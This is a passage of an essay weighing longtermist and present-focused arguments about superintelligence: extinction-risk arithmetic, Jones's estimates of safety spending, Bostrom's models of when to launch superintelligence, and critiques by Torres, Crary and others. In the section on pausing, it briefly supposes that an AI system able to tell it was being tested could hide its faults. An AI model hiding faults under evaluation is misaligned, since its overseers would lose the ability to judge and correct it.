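Growing wisdom is the least precise of these suggestions. People might learn to cooperate across borders, for example, but India and China each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so uniting everyone would multiply either country's concern for human survival by less than seven. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that growing wealth might also make people spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main threats come from technology, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous.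 Settlements on other planets have also been suggested as protection. They would help most against natural disasters, but Ord puts the risk these pose to humanity at only one in 10,000 per century.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth reason, that AI will end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. The singularity hypothesis supplies this reason. An aligned superintelligence could look for engineered plagues and prevent wars for as long as its machines ran, without having to pass its wisdom on to its children as a wiser generation of people would.

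But the required standard of safety is extremely high. Even at a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, civilisation would last a million years on average, and Bostrom's calculation depends on it lasting much longer. Nobody has experience of any institution that reliable. If several rival superintelligences emerged instead of one, they might invent new weapons faster than they learned to control them, which could increase the danger.

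A single ruler would avoid such rivalry, but the stability that let it prevent every catastrophe would also make it very hard to remove if its goals were wrong. A permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe. The safe future therefore requires people to give a ruler almost unlimited power and to choose its goals well, probably with little time.

A longtermist can answer that none of this has to be likely. If there is a 1 per cent chance that later risk falls to 0.01 per cent and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent, halving this century's risk still gains more than 10v in expectation, compared with 0.5v if later risk is certain to stay at 20 per cent. This answer is correct for anyone who follows expected value, but nearly all of the gain comes from a possibility that the longtermist thinks is unlikely.

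### Effects that fade

A benefit to the far future can also disappear without an extinction. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls the events that cause this "exogenous nullifying events". Harris's summary describes two types. A later disaster may undo what people achieve today, or later events may bring about the same good result anyway, so that today's effort no longer makes a difference.

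Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to fund about 20,000 hours of work on reducing existential risk, which is two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. His deliberately low estimate is that this would improve humanity's chances by 2 × 10^−14, which amounts to assuming that all the work of those thousand years would together improve them by one percentage point.

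If ten billion people stayed on Earth, a change that small would be worth 0.0002 years of healthy life for each year it lasted, so it would have to last 50 million years to match the health programmes. Space settlement makes matching them much easier, because the stakes grow as civilisation spreads. In Tarsney's model of expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, the long-term option is better if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below about 0.0135 per cent, or roughly 1.3 per cent per century. A constant extinction risk of 20 per cent per century implies a yearly risk more than sixteen times the yearly limit.

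Nobody knows this rate, so anyone who follows expected value has to average over many possible rates. The lowest rates dominate the average because they allow effects to last for millions of years. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to stake everything on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains, but that on some plausible views of the world the case depends on that willingness.

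A singularity would probably make events that nullify earlier work more frequent at first, but it could later make them rarer by locking in whatever arrangement emerged. If a century of change happens in ten years, most of today's laws, institutions and research may be obsolete by the end. To have a lasting effect, work done now has to influence the transition itself.

It is also hard to know what to aim for. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would not have thought of promoting science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They reply that people must act on the evidence they have, and that a calculation can include a catch-all entry for possibilities nobody has thought of. This is right as a rule for rational choice, but it offers little reassurance that the choice will turn out well. Preventing extinction is less likely to be the wrong aim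 than designing institutions for digital beings, because it doesn't require knowing what later generations will value.

### Tiny probabilities

Many people who use expected value in ordinary life reject it when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose a person can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^18. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but if she takes it, she will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people she could have saved will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always recommends such gambles when the prize is large enough.

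Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Their reply, which draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, starts with the certain benefit and repeatedly replaces it with a slightly less probable but much larger one, until only a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is left. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must reject one of these steps or have circular preferences. Rejecting a step means turning down any increase in the benefit, however great, because its probability is very slightly lower. This is an uncomfortable position, though many people will find it less uncomfortable than letting the thousand die.

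Greaves and MacAskill also say that the probabilities aren't that small. On their figures, a billion dollars spent on AI safety lowers the odds of catastrophe by one in 100,000, while people sensibly wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive that carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. This is a good reply for a government. It is less convincing for somebody with $10,000, whose share of the effect is one in ten billion and who could instead buy enough bed nets to save two or three lives. She might reasonably think of herself as one contributor to the billion-dollar effort, but her own donation will almost certainly make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

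If AI catastrophe is both likely and easy to prevent, longtermists can escape the charge of fanaticism by relying less on tiny probabilities. But this can make Thorstad's challenge more pressing, because they still have to explain why the future would be long once that danger had passed.

### Whether the lives would be good, and whether that is enough

All the numbers about extinction rely on the impersonal view, because the person-affecting view gives the 10^24 possible lives no weight. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, but say it doesn't undermine their case about AI. If a superintelligence took over, or a dictator used one to stay in power forever, there could still be an enormous population, so the choice would affect how good those lives are rather than whether they exist.

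This helps only with some person-affecting views. Different choices today will lead to different people being born, so nobody in a bad future would have been better off in the good one. A view that counts only people who already exist gives no reason to prefer either future, except for its effects on those people. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. They point out that most damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any climate policy will change who those people are. A view that ignores them has trouble explaining why that damage matters. This is a strong objection to ignoring future people altogether, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to create more of them. Many people hold the intermediate view that creating miserable lives is wrong but nobody has to create happy ones.

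Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, which he calls a weak assumption. He says that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide the minimum conditions for a decent life. But it might choose not to, just as people could treat farm animals much better than they do. Digital minds might be easier to exploit because their owners could copy them cheaply and switch off those that complained. If most future lives were bad, a larger future would be worse and preventing extinction would do harm.

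Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on AI would still be worthwhile, because it could improve a long future whether or not that future would otherwise be good. Doubts about the quality of the future can even strengthen the case for such work. Suppose humanity will almost certainly survive, with a 60 per cent chance of a future worth V and a 40 per cent chance of an equally bad one, worth −V. Survival is then worth 0.2V on average, so raising its probability by one percentage point gains 0.002V. Moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 0.02V, ten times as much. On these figures, a longtermist should worry more about who or what will control the future than about whether humanity survives.

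## What people alive now stand to gain or lose

Someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist can reject most of the argument for putting the far future first, but still has reason to care about the singularity. If it comes within a few decades, it will affect people who are already alive. A superintelligence could kill them, which would make safety a present-focused priority, like preventing a pandemic. It could also cure their diseases and perhaps ageing, in which case delay would mean more deaths. These possibilities support opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI, but not about whether to fund safety research.

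### Paying for safety out of self-interest

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates what safety is worth to people who care only about themselves. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

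The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of its output on AI safety every year for the decade. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

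The 8.1 per cent is too uncertain to use as a budget, because it is an average over ranges that Jones chose without knowing the true values. The effectiveness of safety spending is the least certain of these. But present spending is so low that even a rough estimate supports an increase. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right figure is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism, which would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more.

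### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also considers only people who already exist, but emphasises the harm of delay. About 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. Suppose the only options are to launch it now or never, and let x be the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

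(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. This is a break-even point for average lifespan, and Bostrom has since said that he did not mean it as an acceptable level of risk.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence cured some diseases but left ageing alone, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67 per cent. Both risks are still very high by ordinary standards, but under these assumptions it no longer follows that almost any gamble is worth taking.

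### How long to wait

Superintelligence can be delayed without being abandoned. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people will die before it arrives. A simplified example, using illustrative numbers rather than forecasts, shows how these two effects balance.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this risk at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year. Suppose also that a person simply wants the best chance of living to see a successful launch. Let p be the current launch risk and m the background hazard, her yearly risk of dying from something else. Waiting another year lowers the launch risk by 0.10p. It also exposes her to the risk m, but dying first costs her something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost of waiting is m(1 − p). The gain and the cost are equal when

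p = m / (m + 0.10).

Someone with 40 years left on average has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. She should want to wait until the launch risk falls to 20 per cent, which takes about 9 years, and no longer.

Someone who cares about the survival of humanity can use the same formula, but her background hazard is the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that risk is 0.01 per cent a year, the launch should wait until its own risk falls to 0.1 per cent, which takes about 62 years.

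| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a present person lives to see success | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 64% | 80% |
| 30 years | 2.5% | 46% | 97% |
| 62 years | 0.1% | 21% | 99% |

The danger and the pace of research are the same under both moral views. The best date differs by half a century because the background hazard is individual deaths under one view and only the end of civilisation under the other.

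A 9-year wait is probably too short even for people who care only about the living. A constant hazard of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people die early. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Using that rate as the hazard raises the best wait to nearly 20 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

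Bostrom uses the 2.5 per cent hazard and also counts the years that people live before the launch. For the same 50 per cent starting risk, his formula gives no wait if safety research lowers the risk by 1 per cent a year, 8.8 years if it lowers it by 5 per cent, 9.4 years for 10 per cent and 3.9 years for 50 per cent. Very slow research reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast research soon makes the risk low enough to launch. The longest waits come from a high starting risk and slow progress. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 31 years.

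The prospect of very long lives increases both the harm of delay and the value of safety. If success brings 1,400 years of life, each percentage point cut from the launch risk adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive at the time. On Bostrom's assumptions, raising the speed of safety research from 5 to 10 per cent a year would increase life expectancy from about 774 to 910 years, with the launch at the best date in each case. Someone who accepts his case against long delays should therefore be at least as willing as Jones to pay for safety research.

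### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

People may care less about a year of life the further away it is, and life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the example in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Yearly discount on future life | Quality of life after success | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
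| None | same as now | 9.4 years |
| 3% | same as now | 11.3 years |
| None | twice as good | 9.2 years |
| 3% | twice as good | 6.7 years |
| 3% | ten times as good | 4.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting if life will be no better after the launch, because it shrinks the value of distant centuries more than that of the next few decades. It favours an earlier launch if life will be much better, because impatient people want the improvement soon. But even an infinitely good life would not bring the wait below 3.6 years, since people can enjoy it only if the launch succeeds.

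Most people would also value an extra decade less if they already had a thousand years ahead of them. A typical estimate of this effect from health economics raises the 6.7 years to about 8.4. In this example, counting the survival of humanity instead of individuals changes the answer far more than any of these adjustments.

People of different ages have conflicting interests, which the averages hide. Suppose a 60-year-old has a 1 per cent chance of dying this year and an 80-year-old has a 6 per cent chance, with both risks rising by a tenth each year. By the simplified formula, the 60-year-old should want to wait about nine years and the 80-year-old about two. A young person whose yearly risk stayed at 0.2 per cent should want to wait more than 30 years. People who are poor or in bad health should also favour an early launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

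Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier. This is plausible for the old and the sick but less clear for the poor, since populations in poor countries are much younger, although he argues that their youth doesn't fully make up for their shorter lives. The conclusion would reverse if about 70 years were a full life and anything beyond it added little. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection, and a launch could deprive them of the decades they were due.

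Bostrom rejects this view of a full life. He thinks it seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to have excellent health for the rest of it. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose, but not of how much anyone would value a ninth century of life.

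### Moving fast, then pausing

The calculations so far have assumed that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they could then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. On these assumptions, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely, an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

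He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is but can test it. Their best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This requires them to be willing to act on bad results.

The advice depends on two assumptions that could easily be wrong. The first is that safety research goes much faster once the finished system exists. It might, but a system that could tell it was being tested could hide its faults, and research on it would then be less informative than research on weaker systems. The second is that developers who hurry to the final stage will be able to stop there. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only months apart. A company could use up its lead taking extra precautions, but racing to finish first gives its rivals a reason to race too, and may leave no company with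 a lead.

Bostrom prefers this kind of voluntary pause to a government ban, which he says could fail in many ways. A ban could come too early and discredit later warnings. It could push the work into secret military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. These are real dangers, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

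### Longer lives are worth more risk than greater wealth

Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, and the case for haste is very different without a cure. But even a small chance of one has a large effect on Bostrom's first calculation. If success would bring a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years and a 90 per cent chance of living the usual 40, the average is 176 years and the break-even risk is 77 per cent. With only a 1 per cent chance of a cure, the break-even risk is still 25 per cent. A person who took that risk would be accepting a one-in-four chance of dying now for less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a very long life. Critics of longtermism object to its reliance on small probabilities of enormous benefits, and the same problem arises here even though the calculation counts only people alive now.

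Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this would greatly weaken the case for haste. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. People who expect longevity escape velocity soon, even without superintelligence, therefore have less reason to hurry.

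*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much depends on medicine rather than wealth. Jones first supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year it runs. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, people should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should not run it at all. If well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume, they should stop after about four and a half years even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, having taken a total risk of 4 per cent.

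Jones then considers a one-time risk from adopting the AI. In his middle case, where well-being has a ceiling, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limits rise to 29 and 30 per cent respectively.

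Extra money does little for someone close to the ceiling, but extra years of life can be weighed directly against the risk of losing the years she already has. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so a life expectancy of 100 years is worth 50 undiscounted years and one of 200 is worth about 67. Since 50 is three-quarters of 67, the longer life alone would justify a risk of death of about 25 per cent. Someone who expects a singularity to bring abundance but no great medical advance should therefore be very cautious, however great the abundance.

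### What the averages leave out

Jones warns that his model treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Bostrom's calculation has this feature too. Its result would be the same if launching superintelligence, instead of carrying a 97 per cent chance of extinction, were certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would agree to that, even though about 240 million people would be left to have children and carry on what they valued. Anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after their own death should think the chance of extinction is worse.

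Bostrom has replied that killing part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people will object to such unequal results. These points help explain why the massacre would be wrong, but they don't make the gamble any better.

Extinction also can't be corrected. Delay is just as final for those who die during it, and 62 million deaths a year is a very serious loss. But people who discover that they have waited too long can launch the following year and save everyone who is still alive, whereas they can't save anyone if they discover that they launched too early.

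An average lifespan also does not show who receives the extra years. Suppose a successful superintelligence is certain to cure ageing, but only one person in ten gets the treatment. The average is again 176 years and the break-even risk is again 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would now be risking their lives for someone else's benefit. Some outcomes could also be worse than death. If rulers used superintelligence to keep people alive in misery for 1,400 years, each percentage point of chance of that outcome would cancel a percentage point of chance of success.

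The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to what Bostrom leaves out about consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, though not unanimous consent, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models maximise. If someone offered them a thousand-year life in return for a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse, he expects most would find the offer absurd, and he considers it paternalistic to tell them they have misunderstood their own interests.

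His prediction about public opinion is a guess, and in a majority vote the young and healthy could outvote people who will die without new treatments. But the surgery comparison supports him on consent. A patient may refuse an operation even if it would probably lengthen her life, and a surgeon who operated anyway would seriously wrong her. With superintelligence, nobody can refuse for herself alone, so some collective decision has to replace individual consent. A calculation of average life expectancy can inform that decision but can't replace it.

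Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste while keeping a way to disown the conclusion, because Bostrom writes that he adopts the person-affecting view only for analysis. Bostrom has replied to such complaints that he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks that if ethics is complicated, it helps to work out what each part of it implies, and that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible people. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of presenting the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence, since that comparison leaves out everyone who might live later.

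Most people care about somebody who will outlive them. Bostrom argues that this makes little difference, because grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by grandchildren who want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. That may be roughly true among people now alive, but it leaves out the wish for one's children to be able to have children, or for humanity to continue.

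Even a modest wish to benefit later generations delays the best launch date considerably. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best date for people alive now is 9.4 years away and gives them a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

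## The objection from urgent present need

Many critics would not begin by comparing launch dates or counting future lives. They start from the fact that people are already dying of causes that money could prevent. A critic who wants donors to buy malaria nets instead of paying for research on superintelligence may have any of four objections in mind:

- People who are suffering now have a stronger claim on us than people who may never exist.
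- Donors should deal with harms they know how to remedy before they turn to speculative ones.
- Concern for the far future ignores injustice and protects those who cause it.
- Talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from the harms that AI already does.

Answering one of these complaints often leaves the others unanswered. For instance, good evidence that AI could soon kill everyone would weaken the complaint about speculation but not the complaint about injustice.

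### People who suffer now

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic statement of the claims of living people in a 1947 address in Brussels, *Utopia and Violence* (Popper, 1948). He advised politicians to fight concrete evils such as poverty and disease instead of working towards an ideal society. He wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and that neither the amount of happiness promised nor the number of generations enjoying it could justify such a sacrifice. He thus rejected multiplying happiness by the number of generations, which the argument for the far future relies on.

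Popper argues that people can usually agree on which evils are intolerable, because the victims can describe them, but that no argument can settle which ideal society is best. So anyone determined to build one has to silence those who prefer another for as long as the work takes. He also points out that every generation is transient. If we may sacrifice this generation for the next, then we may sacrifice the next for the one after, and the benefit might never arrive.

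That last point is a good reply to someone who demands sacrifices from every generation. It is weaker against a longtermist who thinks the present period is uniquely dangerous, since she asks for a special effort only until the danger has passed. Popper's rule also allows much work against extinction. In the same address he feared that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within a decade, and he supported an international court and police force to prevent wars. His rule forbids harming people now to bring about a splendid future, for example by seizing power to fill the galaxy with happy minds.

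As Chugg recalls in *What we don't owe the future*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" that distance should not affect our moral decisions. A child with malaria on another continent deserves help as much as one next door. This is a strong argument for giving to the poor, but longtermists can use it too, because if distance in space makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why distance in time should. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who first wrote on the subject as Phil Torres and is one of longtermism's fiercest critics, accepts this but thinks the important difference is between people who will exist and people who merely could.

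In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, Torres describes two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises by one in 100 million the chance that 10^14 people will exist in the far future, which also adds a million lives in expectation. On the impersonal view the buttons are equally good, but most people would press the first without hesitating. If the second button worked by preventing extinction, it would also save an expected 80 or so of the eight billion people now alive, still far fewer than the million saved by the first.

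In *A harmful idea*, Torres adds two cases to separate caring about future people from wanting more of them. Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will stop a million people from being born then. The loss of happiness is the same, yet Joey's act seems far worse. So we can care as much about the people of the year 3000 as about our neighbours without thinking that we owe anyone the chance to be born.

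In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, written while she was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, Balwit (2021) replies by imagining a world in which everyone becomes sterile. Would-be parents would be unhappy, but Balwit thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres answers that no one mourns "Jack", who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't. This answer is more convincing for Jack than for the end of humanity, which many people would regret without pitying anyone in particular. That regret is a reason to want humanity to continue, but not a reason to think a future with 10^24 people is a trillion times as important as one with 10^12.

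In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) considers the idea that our choices this century might decide whether intelligent life ever fills the galaxy. He suggests a way to avoid choosing between present and future priorities, which is to reduce the risk of extinction by means that also help people now. He says that helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely to do good as almost anything else if this is the decisive moment, and will have done good even if it isn't. The Prindle Institute (2022) largely agrees, and suggests this might work because juster societies, with better values and more people able to use their talents, should respond better to crises.

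If Singer is right about the decisive moment, relieving poverty can hardly be a mistake. However, he gives no evidence for that claim, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best ways to help the poor were also among the best ways to make AI safe. His suggestion fits slow dangers, which later, better-educated generations would have to manage. But a child who starts school this year will be in her twenties before she can do much about AI, and by then a singularity on Kurzweil's timetable would be almost complete.

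Singer also warns that Marx never imagined that a regime ruling in his name would terrorise its people. Balwit answers that longtermists have discussed this danger. One could add that almost any view that ranks some goals above others can be used to excuse cruelty, though a goal worth 10^24 lives is a bigger excuse than most. A firm rule against harming people for the sake of the goal would remove the excuse, and a person can follow it while giving all her spare money to AI safety.

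### A disaster that humanity survives

Torres's best-known example is climate change. In 2020 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, said that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres thinks the remark follows from longtermist arithmetic. If a climate disaster killed a billion people, but humanity recovered and went on to produce 10^24 more lives, the dead would be one quadrillionth of that total. Someone who only added up lives would therefore rather lower the chance of extinction by two in a quadrillion than prevent the disaster. Bostrom once wrote that even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples" in the big picture.

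The same arithmetic makes climate change extremely important in absolute terms. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000. Even if only 10^14 people are still to come, the expected loss is 100 billion lives, about twelve times the number of people alive today. Climate change looks minor only in comparison with AI, which Ord gives a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe. But donors with limited money still have to rank causes, and Torres objects to this ranking.

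The reasons behind it are also strange. On these numbers, nearly all the harm of climate change comes from the small chance that humanity never recovers, and hardly any from people starving or drowning. A longtermist might therefore prefer research on extreme warming to sea walls for Bangladesh, even if the sea walls would certainly save many more people this century.

Balwit says that longtermists care about climate change and want more done about it. In her view, not calling it an existential risk is a matter of definition, just as calling one crime a murder and another a genocide does not excuse the murder. Longtermists also put less money into it, she says, partly because other people already spend so much. She accuses Torres of quoting Bostrom selectively. Torres left out that Bostrom's advice to make existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four" was for standard utilitarians.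 Bostrom also described the collapse of civilisation as "a small misstep for mankind", but went on to say that perhaps we should view both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

In *A harmful idea*, Torres replies to the first half of Balwit's article almost line by line. Torres denies having said that longtermists don't care about the climate, and says the criticism was aimed at a view, not at the character of the people who hold it. Torres also argues that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays no role in Bostrom's theory, whereas the concept of existential risk determines where the money goes.

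Balwit is right about the quotations, because a conclusion that holds only for utilitarians is much less alarming than one presented as unconditional advice. But Torres is right that expressing sympathy does not change how priorities are ranked.

Other readers take intermediate positions. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but finds that they don't apply to newer versions of longtermism, especially Ord's. *Remarks about longtermism* argues that Torres confuses longtermism with technological utopianism, but admits that some early longtermists invited the confusion. The newer versions avoid most of the complaints about utopia, but the climate example still applies to them, because the figures that rate the risk from AI a hundred times higher than the risk from climate change are Ord's own.

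### Known harms and speculative ones

David Thorstad, who has doubts about an intelligence explosion and about the value of reducing extinction risk, also argues for working on present problems. In an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, recorded in October 2025, he agreed that the future matters but wanted people to spend more time and money on poverty, global health and animals. Charities can save a life now for about $5,000. Thorstad thinks that anyone who moves money away from such well-tested work has to meet a high standard of proof, and that the arguments about superintelligence don't meet it. He expects many modest doubts to add up, rather than relying on a single decisive objection.

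The best reason to prioritise known harms is that people can learn from their mistakes in tackling them. A charity that hands out bed nets can count deaths, find that its nets have holes and buy better ones. A group that works to prevent an AI catastrophe, by contrast, may never find out whether it prevented anything.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose $1 million could either save 200 lives through proven health programmes or pay for a speculative project that would save 10,000 lives if it worked. Only one such project in a hundred works. If nobody can tell the good projects from the bad, the speculative project saves 100 lives on average, half as many as the health programmes. If reviewers approve every good project and only one in ten of the bad ones, about one approved project in eleven works, and the average rises to more than 900 lives.

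Weak evidence is therefore a reason to discount a promised benefit, and the size of the discount depends on how well reviewers can judge that benefit. Thorstad's caution seems justified in AI safety because nobody has a list of prevented catastrophes against which to check reviewers' judgments. A rule that known harms always come first would be much harder to defend, because it would have stopped governments from preparing for a pandemic until one had begun.

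Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the figures used to argue for far-future priorities in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people. They contrast the chance that a coin lands heads, which comes from many tosses, with the chance that AI destroys humanity, which comes from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened. Multiplying such an opinion by the number of possible future people produces a figure that looks scientific and that no present concern can match.

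Critics are right that these probabilities have no track record. But governments face the same difficulty with war, and a government that refuses to estimate the chance of a war still has to decide how much to spend on defence. If it spends nothing, it has acted as though the chance were very small. A better response is to try a wide range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. With Greaves and MacAskill's figures, it often does.

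The requirement that harms be known and remediable also excludes more than its supporters may want. Authoritarian government is undoubtedly a present evil, but nobody knows how much it costs to keep a country democratic, and a controlled trial to find out can't be run. A donor who insists on a proven cost per life saved will therefore neglect dictatorship as well as superintelligence. Applied strictly, the requirement justifies funding bed nets and vaccines but doesn't justify favoring present problems in general.

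### Injustice, and who profits from ignoring it

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks this preference for measurable results is part of the problem. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary traces longtermism to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. Effective altruists typically compare interventions, such as a vaccine and a school, by how much well-being each produces. Crary objects that this leaves out the institutions that keep people poor. A programme can relieve suffering year after year while the institutions that cause it continue, and it can draw money away from movements that want to change them.

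Crary uses climate change to make a different point from Torres's. She says that Ord and MacAskill consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, all of which fit within the present economic system. They don't seriously consider that protecting the climate might require new values and substantial social change, which their rich supporters would dislike. The damage falls most heavily on racialised and Indigenous people, who are vulnerable largely because of past injustice. Crary thinks longtermism has succeeded because it is compatible with the arrangements that created the danger.

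Suppose a country's factories have flooded a neighbouring island, and the country has $1 billion. It could compensate the islanders or spend the money on preventing engineered pandemics, which would save more lives. Someone who looks only at total well-being has no reason to care who caused the flood. But most people think the country owes the islanders the money, just as a driver who wrecks your car can't refuse to pay on the grounds that a charity would use the money better.

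This is a strong objection to treating every decision as a choice about where money does the most good. It is less damaging to Greaves and MacAskill's definition, which covers only money that isn't tied to any cause. A longtermist can agree that the country must pay its debts first and then argue about the rest. But if Crary is right about where great fortunes come from, their owners may have much less money of their own to give than they suppose.

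Crary anticipates the reply that effective altruists could study both vaccines and social movements. She says they can't, because they try to judge well-being from a detached point of view, and nobody can recognise systematic injustice without understanding its history. She overstates her case, since a person who cares only about consequences still needs to know how institutions work and can read history to find out. Crary is more convincing about what happens in practice, where effective altruists usually favour interventions whose benefits have been quantified.

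She also rejects Singer's compromise. Longtermism without the far future would be effective altruism, which she thinks overlooks injustice in the same way.

In his 2013 doctoral thesis, the longtermist Nick Beckstead suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Torres says that such reasoning supports white supremacy. Balwit answers that Beckstead thought all lives equally valuable in themselves, was discussing only side effects on later generations, and gave to charities for the world's poor while he was a student. She adds that donations go further in poor countries, so other things are not equal.

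Saving a life certainly doesn't cost the same in rich and poor countries. If saving one in America cost the $10 million that American agencies are willing to pay, it would cost 2,000 times as much as Thorstad's $5,000, and its effects on later generations would have to be 2,000 times as good to make up the difference. But Torres replies that a theory is already flawed if only the price of bed nets stops it from favouring the rich. The same reasoning also takes the wealth of rich countries as given, even where they gained it at the expense of poorer ones. Beckstead's generosity reflects well on him but does little to defend the argument.

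### Harms that AI does already

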